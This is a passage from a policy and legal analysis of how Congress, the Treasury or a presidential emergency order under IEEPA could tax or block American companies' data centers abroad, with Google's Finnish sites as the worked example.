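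Congress could also tax the rent American companies pay for overseas data centers. The staff propose something similar for data centers in space, where American customers would withhold tax from their payments if the operator claimed to be outside the United States. In Finland, Google's local subsidiary would probably pay the rent, so the law would have to cover payments by subsidiaries too.

### The HIRE Act

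The closest recent model for such a tax on payments is the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, introduced it to discourage companies from sending service jobs abroad. It would put a 25 percent excise tax on payments that American businesses make to foreign persons for labor or services benefiting consumers in the United States. If the work serves customers in several countries, the tax would apply only to the American share.

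The bill would also stop companies from deducting either the payment or the tax from their taxable income. At the current 21 percent corporate rate, a deductible $100 payment to a foreign call center costs a profitable company $79 after tax. Under the HIRE Act it would cost $125, an increase of 58 percent. A company that failed to pay the tax would face a monthly penalty of 50 percent of the unpaid amount, up from 0.5 percent. The Treasury would write rules to prevent avoidance through related companies, and the revenue would go into a fund for retraining workers.

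As written, the bill would collect little tax from Google's data centers in Finland. It would tax foreign work for American consumers, and the Finnish sites are more likely to serve Europeans. If Google's American parent paid its Finnish subsidiary €1 billion a year for computing and 5 percent of that computing served people in the United States, the tax would be €12.5 million. To serve Trump's purpose, Congress would have to drop the link to American consumers and tax the data centers or their use wherever the customers are.

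Critics objected that the HIRE Act would raise costs faster than it created jobs. A column in Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) called it "functionally a service-sector tariff" and warned that companies could not immediately find enough trained workers in the US. A tax on overseas data centers would face a similar problem, because the US is short of power and of communities willing to host them.

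Moreno's bill has made little progress. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* reports a failed attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The current text went to the Finance Committee on 6 October 2025 and seems to have stayed there. It will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The accounting firm EisnerAmper warned clients not to confuse it with an immigration bill also called the "HIRE Act", whose reintroduction made some people think Moreno's bill was advancing.

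Moreno's newer idea, a tax on data centers, would make it more expensive to build them in the United States. *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that he wants a federal tax equal to the full value of any tax incentive a state or local government gives a data center.

### What the Constitution requires

The Constitution requires "all Bills for raising Revenue" to originate in the House of Representatives. Moreno, Warner and Wyden are all senators, so a tax like theirs would have to pass as part of a bill that began in the House. The Senate can change such a bill drastically. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax that senators had substituted for an inheritance tax in a House bill. The rule therefore gives House leaders early influence over a tax, but would not stop one that both chambers supported.

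The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make little sense for buildings overseas. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts included taxes on land and personal property in that category. A yearly tax on owning a data center, or the chips inside it, would therefore invite a challenge. Taxes on particular uses of property have fared better in court. The Supreme Court upheld the federal gift tax in *Bromley v. McCaughn* (1929) because it fell on the act of giving. A careful drafter would therefore tax building or operating a data center, or installing chips in it.

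Google's lawyers might also argue that a 25 percent charge is really a penalty, citing *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). Congress had imposed a tax of 10 percent of a company's yearly profits for employing children, and a North Carolina furniture maker owed more than $6,000 for one boy under 14. The Court struck the tax down as a penalty because the charge was the same for one child on one day as for hundreds all year, an employer who did not know the child's age owed nothing, and labor inspectors helped enforce it. In the 2012 health insurance case, the Court applied the same considerations and upheld the payment for going without insurance as a tax. The payment could not exceed the typical price of insurance, it did not depend on anyone's knowledge of wrongdoing, and the IRS collected it without criminal prosecutions.

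A tax that rises with construction spending and goes to the IRS looks much more like the insurance payment. A charge of 10 percent of a company's worldwide profits for having any foreign data center, with Commerce Department inspectors checking for violations, would look like the child labor tax. Google might still lose a challenge to that charge. The Court struck down the child labor tax in 1922 because it considered the tax a penalty and had already held, in a decision it later overruled, that Congress could not ban child labor directly. Congress can regulate foreign commerce, so judges could uphold a penalty on building abroad under that power.

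Whether Congress called the charge a "tax" would still affect when a company could sue. The Anti-Injunction Act generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so the taxpayer has to pay first and then ask for a refund. The insurance case could go ahead before anyone had paid because Congress had called that charge a "penalty" in the statute. If Congress wrote "tax", Google might have to pay hundreds of millions of euros before a court heard its argument.

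Congress could also make the tax retroactive, within limits. The leading case, *United States v. Carlton* (1994), concerned a deduction that Congress created in 1986 for estates that sold shares to employee ownership plans. Jerry Carlton, an executor, bought shares and sold them to such a plan at a loss, but saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. In December 1987, Congress limited the deduction to shares the deceased had owned and applied that limit from the date the deduction began. The Supreme Court upheld the retroactive change because Congress had a legitimate purpose and had reached back only a little more than a year.

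That ruling may not fully protect a data center tax. The Court distinguished *Untermyer v. Anderson* (1928) partly because that case involved an entirely new tax. *Untermyer* had stopped the government from applying the first gift tax to gifts made before it became law. A tax on overseas data centers would also be new. But a tax passed in September 2027 and applied from 1 January would probably survive, because it would reach back less than nine months and follow a public warning from the president. The treatment of existing contracts would matter more to Google. Congress exempted earlier commitments from Kennedy's tax, and a similar exemption could cover much of the Finnish project.

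Trump's focus on a single project creates another risk, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a law cutting off the pay of three named federal employees whom Congress considered subversive. Singling someone out does not always make a law unconstitutional, and in 1977 the Court upheld a law on former President Nixon's papers because it served purposes other than punishment. A data center tax on every American company above a certain size would be fairly safe from this kind of challenge. A tax that named Google, or was written so that only Google would owe it, would give the company a much better case, especially if members of Congress repeated Trump's talk of "tremendous penalties".

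### Finding the votes

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans hold 53 seats until 3 January 2027, so a tax that all of them supported would still need votes from seven Democrats. They have a much thinner margin in the House, where they won 220 seats to the Democrats' 215 in 2024.

*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans in November, giving them at least 54 in the new Congress. It also cites an Associated Press estimate that they would win about 255 House seats. Those figures date from the day after the election, but later counts will not change who has the majority. Even if every Senate Republican backed the tax, they would now need at least 14 Democrats. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) cites The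 Verge's view that Trump's promise could be harder to keep once the new members arrive.

Reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that requires certain committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The Senate can then pass the resulting bill by simple majority after limited debate. Republicans have the votes to do this in December, but they would have very little time. In 2025, Trump signed their tax law twelve weeks after the final vote on the budget resolution.

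A reconciliation bill also has to satisfy the Byrd rule. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on the objection, and keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes. A bare ban on overseas data centers would almost certainly break the rule, since it raises no money. Adding fines might not be enough, because in 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage in a reconciliation bill even though it would have affected the federal budget.

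An ordinary tax passes this test easily, which gives Trump a reason to prefer a tax to a ban. This advantage weakens as the rate rises. If Congress set the tax at 300 percent, its estimators might expect companies to build no data centers overseas and the tax to raise almost no revenue, and opponents could call it a disguised ban. A 25 percent tax that companies would sometimes pay is much easier to defend. Republicans worked around the same rule in 2017 by cutting the penalty for going without health insurance to zero while keeping the insurance requirement in law.

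From January, Democrats will control the budget resolution. They could pass a data center tax without any Republican votes in Congress, but they would need Trump's signature. Wyden, who is in line to lead the Finance Committee, released draft text for his domestic tax in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, another committee member, is a leading supporter of taxing the AI industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A tax on overseas sites could help them by answering the complaint that their plans push construction abroad.

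Democrats have a political reason to hesitate, though. Daly and Cooper reported that anger about data centers and electricity prices helped elect many of the new Democrats. Those voters would not welcome more data centers in the US. Democrats might agree only if Trump also accepted a tax on domestic sites, which would raise the cost of the construction he wants to encourage.

Even that bargain might not affect Finland. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers, and they asked about sites serving the American market. A rule limited to those sites would stop companies from moving American work abroad to avoid the domestic tax. Google could still build in Hamina and Kajaani for its European users and pay little or none of the US tax.

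## Raising the income tax on foreign data centers

Congress could also change the income tax that American companies already pay, rather than tax construction. Current law lets a company deduct the cost of servers much faster if it uses them in the United States, which favors American sites. But a foreign subsidiary's profits usually face a lower US tax rate than profits earned at home, which favors foreign sites.

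### How the United States taxes foreign profits

American companies usually operate abroad through subsidiaries. Google, for example, has run its data center in Hamina, Finland, through a Finnish subsidiary called Tuike Finland. The subsidiary pays Finnish tax on its profits. Its US parent must also include most of those profits in its own taxable income each year, even if the money stays in Finland. Tax law calls this amount net CFC (controlled foreign corporation) tested income, or NCTI.

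The parent can deduct 40 percent of its NCTI before it applies the 21 percent corporate rate, under a section of the tax code reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Foreign-derived deduction eligible income and net CFC tested income*. The effective rate is therefore:

21% × (1 − 0.40) = 12.6%

The parent then subtracts a credit for 90 percent of the income tax its subsidiary paid abroad, up from 80 percent before the 2025 tax law, according to the accounting firm RSM. Once the foreign rate reaches 14 percent, the credit covers the whole US bill, because 90 percent of 14 percent equals the 12.6 percent US rate. Finland's corporate rate is 20 percent, and its government has announced a cut to 18 percent from 2027. At either rate, Google would normally owe no US tax on its Finnish profits.

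The 2025 law raised the effective rate from 10.5 to 12.6 percent and ended an exemption based on companies' tangible assets abroad, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Budget reconciliation bill signed into law* explains. Companies had been able to exempt yearly profit equal to roughly 10 percent of those assets' value. On $1 billion of new servers, that exempted about the first $100 million. In a country with no corporate income tax, the US tax on that $100 million rose from zero to $12.6 million. In Finland the change made little difference, because credits for Finnish tax already covered the US tax.

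### $1 billion of servers in Texas and in Finland

A company that buys servers for a Texas data center can deduct the full cost in the first year. If it uses them mainly outside the United States, it must spread the deduction evenly over five years. It also gets only half a year's worth in the first year, so $1 billion of servers in Finland produces a first-year deduction of $100 million. Location has little effect on the deduction for the building, because companies deduct its cost over 39 years at home and 40 abroad.

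The table compares the two sites and covers two ways of owning the Finnish one. It assumes that each site later earns $100 million a year after depreciation, that both countries measure profit the same way, and that the company has no other foreign income. It leaves out state taxes and the separate minimum tax on very large companies.

| | Texas, owned by US parent | Finland, owned by Finnish subsidiary | Finland, owned by US parent |
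|---|---|---|---|
| First-year US deduction | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Finnish tax on $100 million of profit | None | $20 million | $20 million |
| US tax before credits | $21 million | $12.6 million | $21 million |
| Credit used | None | $12.6 million | $20 million |
| US tax owed | $21 million | None | $1 million |
| Total tax | $21 million | $20 million | $21 million |

The yearly tax is nearly the same everywhere, so the difference comes from the timing of deductions. A company with enough other profits saves $210 million in tax in the first year by putting $1 billion of servers in Texas. If the parent owns the same servers in Finland, it saves $21 million that year and gets the rest later. At 8 percent interest, the delay costs about $36 million. A 25 percent excise tax on the servers would cost $250 million.

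The delay may cost nothing for a Finnish subsidiary, because slower US deductions add no US tax as long as credits for Finnish tax cover the US bill. The credits equal 90 percent of the Finnish tax, or $18 million, which is $5.4 million more than the parent needs. The parent could use that excess in the same year against US tax on subsidiaries in lower-tax countries.

A company can owe less tax on a Texas site if the site serves foreign customers. The tax code lets a US company deduct 33.34 percent of qualifying income from customers abroad, which lowers the rate on that income to about 14 percent. If all $100 million qualified, the Texas tax would fall to $14 million, $6 million less than the total in Finland. Congress therefore already gives companies some reason to serve Europeans from the United States.

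US tax law also favors domestic research. Companies can deduct domestic research costs immediately but must spread foreign research costs over 15 years, according to Alliance for Competitive Taxation's *Response to Notice 2026-23* (2026), a submission from a business group whose members include Google and Oracle. If a company spends $15 million on research staff in Finland, it can deduct only $500,000 in the first year and $1 million in each full year after that. Most people who run a data center are not researchers, so this rule affects a company's laboratories more than its data centers.

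### What Congress could change

Only Congress can change the tax rates, the credit or the depreciation periods, because the statute sets them. Such changes affect revenue, so they could probably pass through reconciliation. The table applies three of these changes to the Finnish subsidiary's $100 million of profit.

| Change for foreign data centers | US tax | Total with Finnish tax |
|---|---|---|
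| Current law | None | $20 million |
| End the 40% deduction | $3 million | $23 million |
| End the foreign tax credit | $10.1 million | $30.1 million |
| End both | $16.8 million | $36.8 million |

In the last two rows, the parent would still deduct the Finnish tax as a business expense, so the US would tax $80 million instead of $100 million. Congress has restricted credits for one industry before. Since 1975, it has limited the credits oil companies can claim for foreign taxes on oil and gas income. It also denies credits for taxes paid to a few governments, such as Iran's and North Korea's, though it would be unusual to add Finland's.

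These changes would raise little from Google because its data centers mostly serve Google. A Finnish subsidiary that sells computing to its own corporate group earns whatever the group pays it, usually its costs plus a modest markup. If the new sites cost €1.8 billion a year, as assumed in the receipts tax example, and the markup is 8 percent, their taxable profit would be €144 million a year. Ending the 40 percent deduction would cost Google about €4 million a year, or €7 million if Finland cuts its rate to 18 percent. Ending the credit as well would bring the total to about €24 million a year, on a €13 billion project. Other Google companies would report the much larger profits from advertising on Search and YouTube, so a tax limited to data center income would miss those profits.

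Congress could raise more tax by lengthening the depreciation period. If the Finnish subsidiary had to deduct its $1 billion of servers over 20 years, its yearly deduction would drop from $200 million to $50 million. US tax law would then treat it as earning $250 million in a year when it actually earned $100 million. The $18 million of credits would no longer cover the US tax of $31.5 million, so the parent would owe $13.5 million. The company could deduct the remaining cost when it scrapped the servers, but it might not recover all the extra tax because the NCTI rules don't let it carry its Finnish credits to other years.

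Slowing depreciation mostly makes companies pay tax earlier. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, analyzes Senator Warner's bill, which would end immediate deductions for many AI data centers in the United States. The paper's central estimate is that the bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and $29.9 billion over ten years. But by 2034 the bill would be reducing annual tax revenue, because companies would be claiming deductions they would otherwise have taken earlier.

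Warner's bill would also remove most of Texas's current advantage by ending the immediate deduction. A company could still deduct 20 percent of the cost of American servers in the first year, or $200 million in the example. The gap between first-year deductions in Texas and Finland would shrink from $900 million to $100 million. Wyden's domestic plan would end the immediate deduction too. If Trump wants the tax code to keep data centers at home, blocking these proposals may matter more than raising the rate on foreign profits.

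### The cloud income rule

The Treasury Department can write regulations to fill in details the tax code leaves open. The most relevant unfinished regulation is the IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025), proposed in the last week of the Biden administration. It would determine how much of a company's income from cloud services comes from the United States and how much from abroad. Under the code, income from a service comes from the place where the company performs it, which is hard to apply when engineers in California write software that runs on servers in Finland for a customer in Germany.

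The proposed rule would answer with a formula based on three kinds of cost. The first is research and other spending on technology such as software, which the rule divides according to where the company's researchers work. Pay for technical staff counts where they work, and depreciation and rent on equipment count where the equipment is. The location of the customer does not matter. The formula is:

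US share of income = US research, staff and equipment costs ÷ worldwide research, staff and equipment costs

Suppose the US parent owns the Finnish servers and sells cloud services from them. In one year it spends $300 million on research, all of it in the United States, and $50 million on technical staff, half of it there. Depreciation on the Finnish servers is $200 million. The US share is ($300 million + $25 million) ÷ $550 million, or 59 percent, even though every server is in Finland.

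This affects the company's tax because it can credit foreign taxes only against US tax on foreign income. If its costs divide in the same proportions, only $41 million of its $100 million profit counts as foreign. It paid Finland $20 million but can credit at most 21 percent of that $41 million, or $8.6 million. Its US bill would be $12.4 million instead of $1 million, leaving aside any relief under the tax treaty with Finland.

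Treasury would lower the US tax on foreign data centers if it gave more weight to the location of equipment. If equipment were the only factor, all the income from the Finnish servers would be foreign, and the company could use its full Finnish credit. If Treasury left equipment out, the US share would rise to 93 percent and the US bill to $19.5 million. But the extra tax would then depend on where the researchers worked, so a company could reduce it by moving researchers abroad without moving the servers. The Alliance for Competitive Taxation already complains that the proposed formula penalizes American research.

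Google could also avoid most of the effect by keeping the servers in its Finnish subsidiary. The IRS proposes to apply the formula to each company separately, so American engineers who work for the parent would not make the subsidiary's income American. One commenter asked the IRS to count related companies together, because groups often do the technical work in the US and record the income abroad. The IRS declined but promised to keep studying the idea. If it later adopted this approach, the formula could cover the Finnish subsidiary and the foreign business of nearly every American software company.

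The rule has not advanced since early 2025. FR Tracker (2025) lists a public hearing for 17 July 2025, but the rule is not among the 105 projects in the Treasury Department's *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025). In May 2026, the Alliance for Competitive Taxation asked Treasury to withdraw the rule, and no final version has appeared since.

### Other regulations and the courts

Treasury has a more direct way to raise the tax on Google's income in Finland. It can require a parent to count some of its own expenses against its foreign income when calculating the limit on its foreign tax credits. If Treasury assigned $20 million of head-office costs to the subsidiary's income in the earlier example, the credit limit would fall from $12.6 million to $8.4 million, and the parent would owe $4.2 million. The 2025 law bars Treasury from counting interest and research costs this way but leaves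 room for other "directly allocable" expenses. So far Treasury has used its discretion to help companies. *Allocation and Apportionment of Foreign Source Deductions*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes a proposed rule that would count only three narrow groups of deductions. A harsher rule would also apply to foreign factories and shops, unless Treasury could justify singling out data centers.

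Treasury could also try to use the rules on research costs. If an engineer in California develops an AI model by running experiments on servers in Finland, Treasury could try to classify the cost of that computing as foreign research, which Google would have to deduct over 15 years. The rule would target AI work, which takes a great deal of server time, and leave ordinary cloud storage alone, but a court might well decide that research happens where the researcher is. Korte (2026), in *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, reported in July that Treasury was considering new rules on research costs and immediate deductions as part of a campaign to cut regulation.

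Until recently, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still respect a law that clearly gives an agency a choice. Two months later, the US Tax Court applied the decision in *Varian Medical Systems v. Commissioner* (2024). Mismatched starting dates in the 2017 tax law had created a deduction that Congress probably never intended, and Treasury had written a regulation to block it. The court allowed the deduction because the statute's text permitted it.

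The cloud rule would have some legal support. The IRS relies on its general power to write "all needful rules and regulations", but another section of the code specifically lets Treasury set formulas for income earned partly in the US and partly abroad. If Treasury left equipment out of the formula, *Piedras Negras Broadcasting Co. v. Commissioner* (1942) would help Google. In that case, a radio station in Mexico broadcast mainly to American listeners and earned almost all its money from American advertisers. An appeals court agreed that its income was foreign because its broadcasting facilities and employees were in Mexico. Treasury couldn't use a formula to make companies depreciate foreign servers over 20 years, because Congress has set the period at five.

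Regulations also take time. In 2019, Treasury proposed a companion rule on what counts as a cloud transaction, and it finished that rule in January 2025. Any new project would compete for staff with the 121 priorities that Treasury and the IRS announced in September (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan*, 2026). Treasury could make a rule apply sooner by first publishing a notice describing it, because a later regulation can generally apply from the tax year in which the notice appears. But the cloud rule as proposed would cover only tax years that begin after Treasury completes it. If Treasury completed it in mid-2027, Google would first apply it in 2028.

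Treasury has moved faster when lowering taxes. The Independent quotes Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that "Treasury has clearly been enacting unlegislated tax cuts". Few people can sue over someone else's tax cut, because they must show that it harmed them. But a company whose taxes rise can pay the higher bill and sue for a refund, which Google could afford to do.

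### How much investment would move

There seems to be no published estimate of the effect of a higher income tax on overseas data centers. Lautz and colleagues did not estimate how much investment the domestic proposals would drive abroad. In a 2003 review of 25 studies on taxes and foreign investment, the economists Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen found that foreign investment in a country typically fell by about 3.3 percent for each percentage point added to the tax rate. That implies that raising the total rate in Finland from 20 to 23 percent would cut investment by about a tenth. But those studies often counted takeovers and loans between affiliates as well as new buildings, and a site that Google pays at cost plus a small markup has little profit to tax.

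Faster deductions lead companies to buy more equipment. Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied more than 120,000 American companies in a 2017 paper and found that earlier versions of the immediate deduction raised eligible investment by about 10 percent in 2001–2004 and 17 percent in 2008–2010. Small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, so the effect on Google would probably be weaker.

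A tax that discourages investment abroad may not bring that investment to the United States. Zwick, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Owen Zidar later used tax records to study the 2017 tax law. They found that its incentives for foreign investment also increased American companies' investment at home, perhaps because a company that grows abroad needs more research and equipment in the United States. If data centers work the same way, a tax that shrinks Google's business in Europe could also reduce its spending in Texas.

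A higher tax on American owners would also give foreign owners an advantage. If Congress ended both the 40 percent deduction and the credit, an American company would keep about $63 million of each $100 million earned in Finland. A Finnish or German owner would still keep $80 million, so it could pay roughly a quarter more for the same site. Mihir Desai and James Hines warned in 2003 that taxing companies differently by nationality shifts assets to the owners who pay the least tax instead of those who can use them best.

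This objection applies most strongly to developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty, whose tenants need space and power and may not care who owns the building. Google's sites depend on its own chips and software, which a foreign buyer could not easily replace. But Google could sell the buildings to a foreign landlord, rent them back, and deduct the rent as a business expense.

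## An emergency order under IEEPA and the outbound investment rules

Trump could act faster, and without Congress, by declaring a national emergency and using IEEPA, the 1977 successor to the statute behind Johnson's investment limits. IEEPA would provide a stronger legal basis for a ban than for a tax. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorize tariffs, and the Court's reasoning would almost certainly rule out a "tremendous tax" on buildings too.

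### What IEEPA requires

To use IEEPA, the president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then declare a national emergency over it. He can use the law's powers only to "deal with" that threat, so an emergency over drug smuggling would not cover data centers.

The president's order must also concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This would be easy to show in Finland, where Google's subsidiary is a Finnish company and the project involves Finnish land, builders and power suppliers. Courts have read the statute's phrase "any interest" broadly. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze a Texas charity's funds because Hamas had an interest in them, whether or not Hamas could have enforced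 that interest in court. The order must also apply to people or property under US jurisdiction, and Google's American parent clearly meets that condition.

Finally, the president can do only what the law lists. It uses nine verbs, and the table shows what each might mean for Google.

| Power | Possible order to Google |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Hand over plans and contracts for the Finnish sites |
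| Block, during an investigation | Pause the project while officials study it |
| Regulate | Follow rules on size, security or who may use the servers |
| Direct or compel | Take a particular step, such as removing certain equipment |
| Nullify or void | Treat a contract as having no effect under US law |
| Prevent or prohibit | Stop paying for, supplying or managing construction |

### The tariff decision

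The most important limit on these powers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He used the drug emergency to put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. He used the trade deficit emergency to put tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. After several increases, the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases, which the Court decided together on 20 February 2026.

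The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to put tariffs on them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. The government agreed that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime, so its whole case depended on IEEPA.

Roberts pointed out that IEEPA's long list of powers does not include tariffs or duties. "Regulate" normally means to control by rules, and the government could not name any law in which the word included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate securities trading, but the government admitted that the agency cannot tax it. IEEPA also lets presidents regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so part of the law would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included the power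 to tax.

No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff, which also weighed against Trump. The government cited the 1975 decision that upheld Nixon's import surcharge under the older wartime law, but Roberts said that one limited ruling from a specialized appeals court did not settle what "regulate" meant.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. He noted that everyone agreed IEEPA lets a president block all imports from China, yet under the Court's reading the president "cannot order even a $1 tariff" on them. The majority replied that tariffs are different in kind from the other powers because they raise revenue. Kavanaugh was right that the result is odd, since it pushes a president who wants a mild restriction toward a severe one. But Congress has good reason to guard the power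 to raise money more closely than the power to forbid, because a president who bans imports gets no money to spend and has to answer for the shortages.

### The major questions doctrine

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, the rule from *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress must clearly authorize powers of great importance. The Court had also used the doctrine in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling about $430 billion in student debt.

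| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | View of the doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and Congress gave no clear authorization |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Congress was clear enough, and the doctrine should not cover foreign affairs |

Only three justices therefore applied the doctrine. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies and refused to make one for tariffs merely because they affect foreign relations. He did not decide whether there should be one for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

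Google would surely argue that a ban on overseas data centers raises a major question too. The three dissenters would probably reject that argument, so Trump would need two more votes. He could seek them from justices who give "prohibit" its ordinary meaning. He would have a harder time if he banned every American data center abroad than if he stopped a few projects, because a full ban would affect a much larger share of the economy.

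### Why a ban is easier than a tax

Roberts's argument was about taxes in general, and nothing in it suggests that "regulate" could include a tax on building data centers in Finland, even though such a tax would not be a tariff. But a ban would use powers that IEEPA names.

Presidents have used those powers to stop American investment before. In March 1995, the oil company Conoco signed a contract to develop two offshore fields in Iran. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton barred Americans from financing or managing oil development there, and Conoco withdrew. Clinton banned new American investment in Burma in 1997, and Biden did the same for Russia in 2022. An emergency order can therefore stop a particular project quickly, but each of these orders targeted a country whose government the United States was already trying to punish. No president seems to have used IEEPA to keep an American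 company from building in an allied country.

Winning in court might also take a while. Two lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025 but put their rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). With a similar delay, Google could lose most of a construction season even if it eventually won.

### Could Trump sell exceptions?

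IEEPA lets a president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Trump could therefore ban overseas data centers and offer licenses to companies that paid. If a license cost 25 percent of construction spending, Google would pay €3.25 billion for permission to build in Finland, the same amount as under the construction tax described earlier.

The government's one useful precedent would be *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford charge license fees on imported oil under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. But in *Learning Resources* the Court refused to extend *Algonquin* to IEEPA. Unlike IEEPA, Section 232 refers to duties and lets the president take whatever action he thinks necessary to adjust imports.

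A court might uphold a small fee that covers the cost of reviewing a license application, though the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most IEEPA programs, charges no such fee. A court could easily conclude that a €3.25 billion license fee is a tax.

Trump would do better to ask for something other than money. He could license the Muhos site on condition that Google add the same computing capacity in Texas or keep certain chips out of Finland. Neither condition would raise revenue, so *Learning Resources* would be less of an obstacle. The condition would still have to deal with the threat he had declared. More capacity in Texas might do that if the threat were losing an AI race to China, but a gift to one of the president's favorite projects would not.

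Fines would not replace the tax either, because companies could not simply plan to pay them. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700, as adjusted for inflation in 2025, or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is greater. If Google spent the full €13 billion in defiance of a ban, it could face penalties of up to €26 billion. Willfully breaking an IEEPA order is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would accept that risk. If officials promised to collect a fixed share of spending and never prosecute, the penalty would amount to a tax.

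### Could a data center in Finland be the threat?

The wording of Trump's emergency declaration would matter a great deal. Mollman reported that Trump presented his plan as part of keeping America's lead over China in AI, and argued that data centers and their jobs should stay in the United States. The first reason fits IEEPA fairly well. Losing data centers and jobs to other countries could count as a threat to the economy, but the source of that threat is less clearly foreign, especially after Trump complained in September about American permits.

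An emergency order could cover data centers in Finland without treating Finland as the threat. When the main export control law lapsed, as it did several times before 2018, presidents declared IEEPA emergencies to keep its controls in force. Those controls covered sensitive goods going to allies as well as rivals, and the stated threat was foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology. Trump could make a similar claim about AI computing.

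Judges would be reluctant to question the president's decision that an emergency existed. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts could not review that decision, and the Supreme Court did not resolve the point. Judges might look harder at whether a ban dealt with the emergency. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade ruled that Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking failed this test because they only put pressure on other governments. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds.

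A construction ban would be more direct than those tariffs because it would stop what Trump objected to. The case for it is weakest on China. Google will use the Finnish sites itself, so the government would have to explain how China could "take" them. A rule about who may use the chips would better address any worry that Chinese companies will rent time on American chips, because an order to stop building in Vaala would also block computing that no Chinese company would use.

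### The exemption for information

In 1988, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars presidents from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The encyclopedia article *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that OFAC has read the exemption narrowly. OFAC's regulations generally do not exempt material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal.

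The exemption stopped Trump from using IEEPA to shut down TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. The Commerce Department planned to ban new downloads first, and later to bar American companies from hosting TikTok's data or carrying its traffic. In September, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban in *TikTok v. Trump*. He found that users were exchanging films, photographs and news, and that the government was probably regulating that exchange indirectly.

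Three people who made videos for the app brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump*, in Pennsylvania. The government argued that it was only restricting business deals between companies. Judge Wendy Beetlestone rejected this argument and blocked the restrictions, including the ban on hosting, in October. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December, partly because the Commerce Department had not properly considered milder options.

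Google could cite these rulings because its Finnish sites will host YouTube and Search. But the argument would be strong only if Trump's order closely resembled the TikTok ban. The 2020 restrictions would have cut Americans off from the app. If Google could not build in Kajaani, Finns could still watch YouTube from servers in Hamina or Texas, perhaps with a little more delay. A construction ban would therefore interfere much less with the exchange of information.

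The argument would be stronger if Trump ordered Google to shut down its Hamina data center, and weaker for a site that only trained AI models and sent nothing to the public. Chatbot output falls between the two. It is plainly information, but OFAC's regulations might not protect it because it does not exist until someone asks a question.

These were also preliminary rulings by trial judges. The Biden administration dropped the restrictions in 2021 before an appeals court could decide whether the judges were right. In 2024, Congress passed a new law to force a sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it without having to interpret IEEPA.

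### Sites that already exist

IEEPA covers the "holding" and "use" of property as well as its acquisition. Trump could therefore try to close Google's existing site in Hamina as well as stop the new ones. President Ronald Reagan similarly ordered American oil companies to stop operating in Libya in 1986. The companies made agreements with the Libyan government to keep their ownership while they were away.

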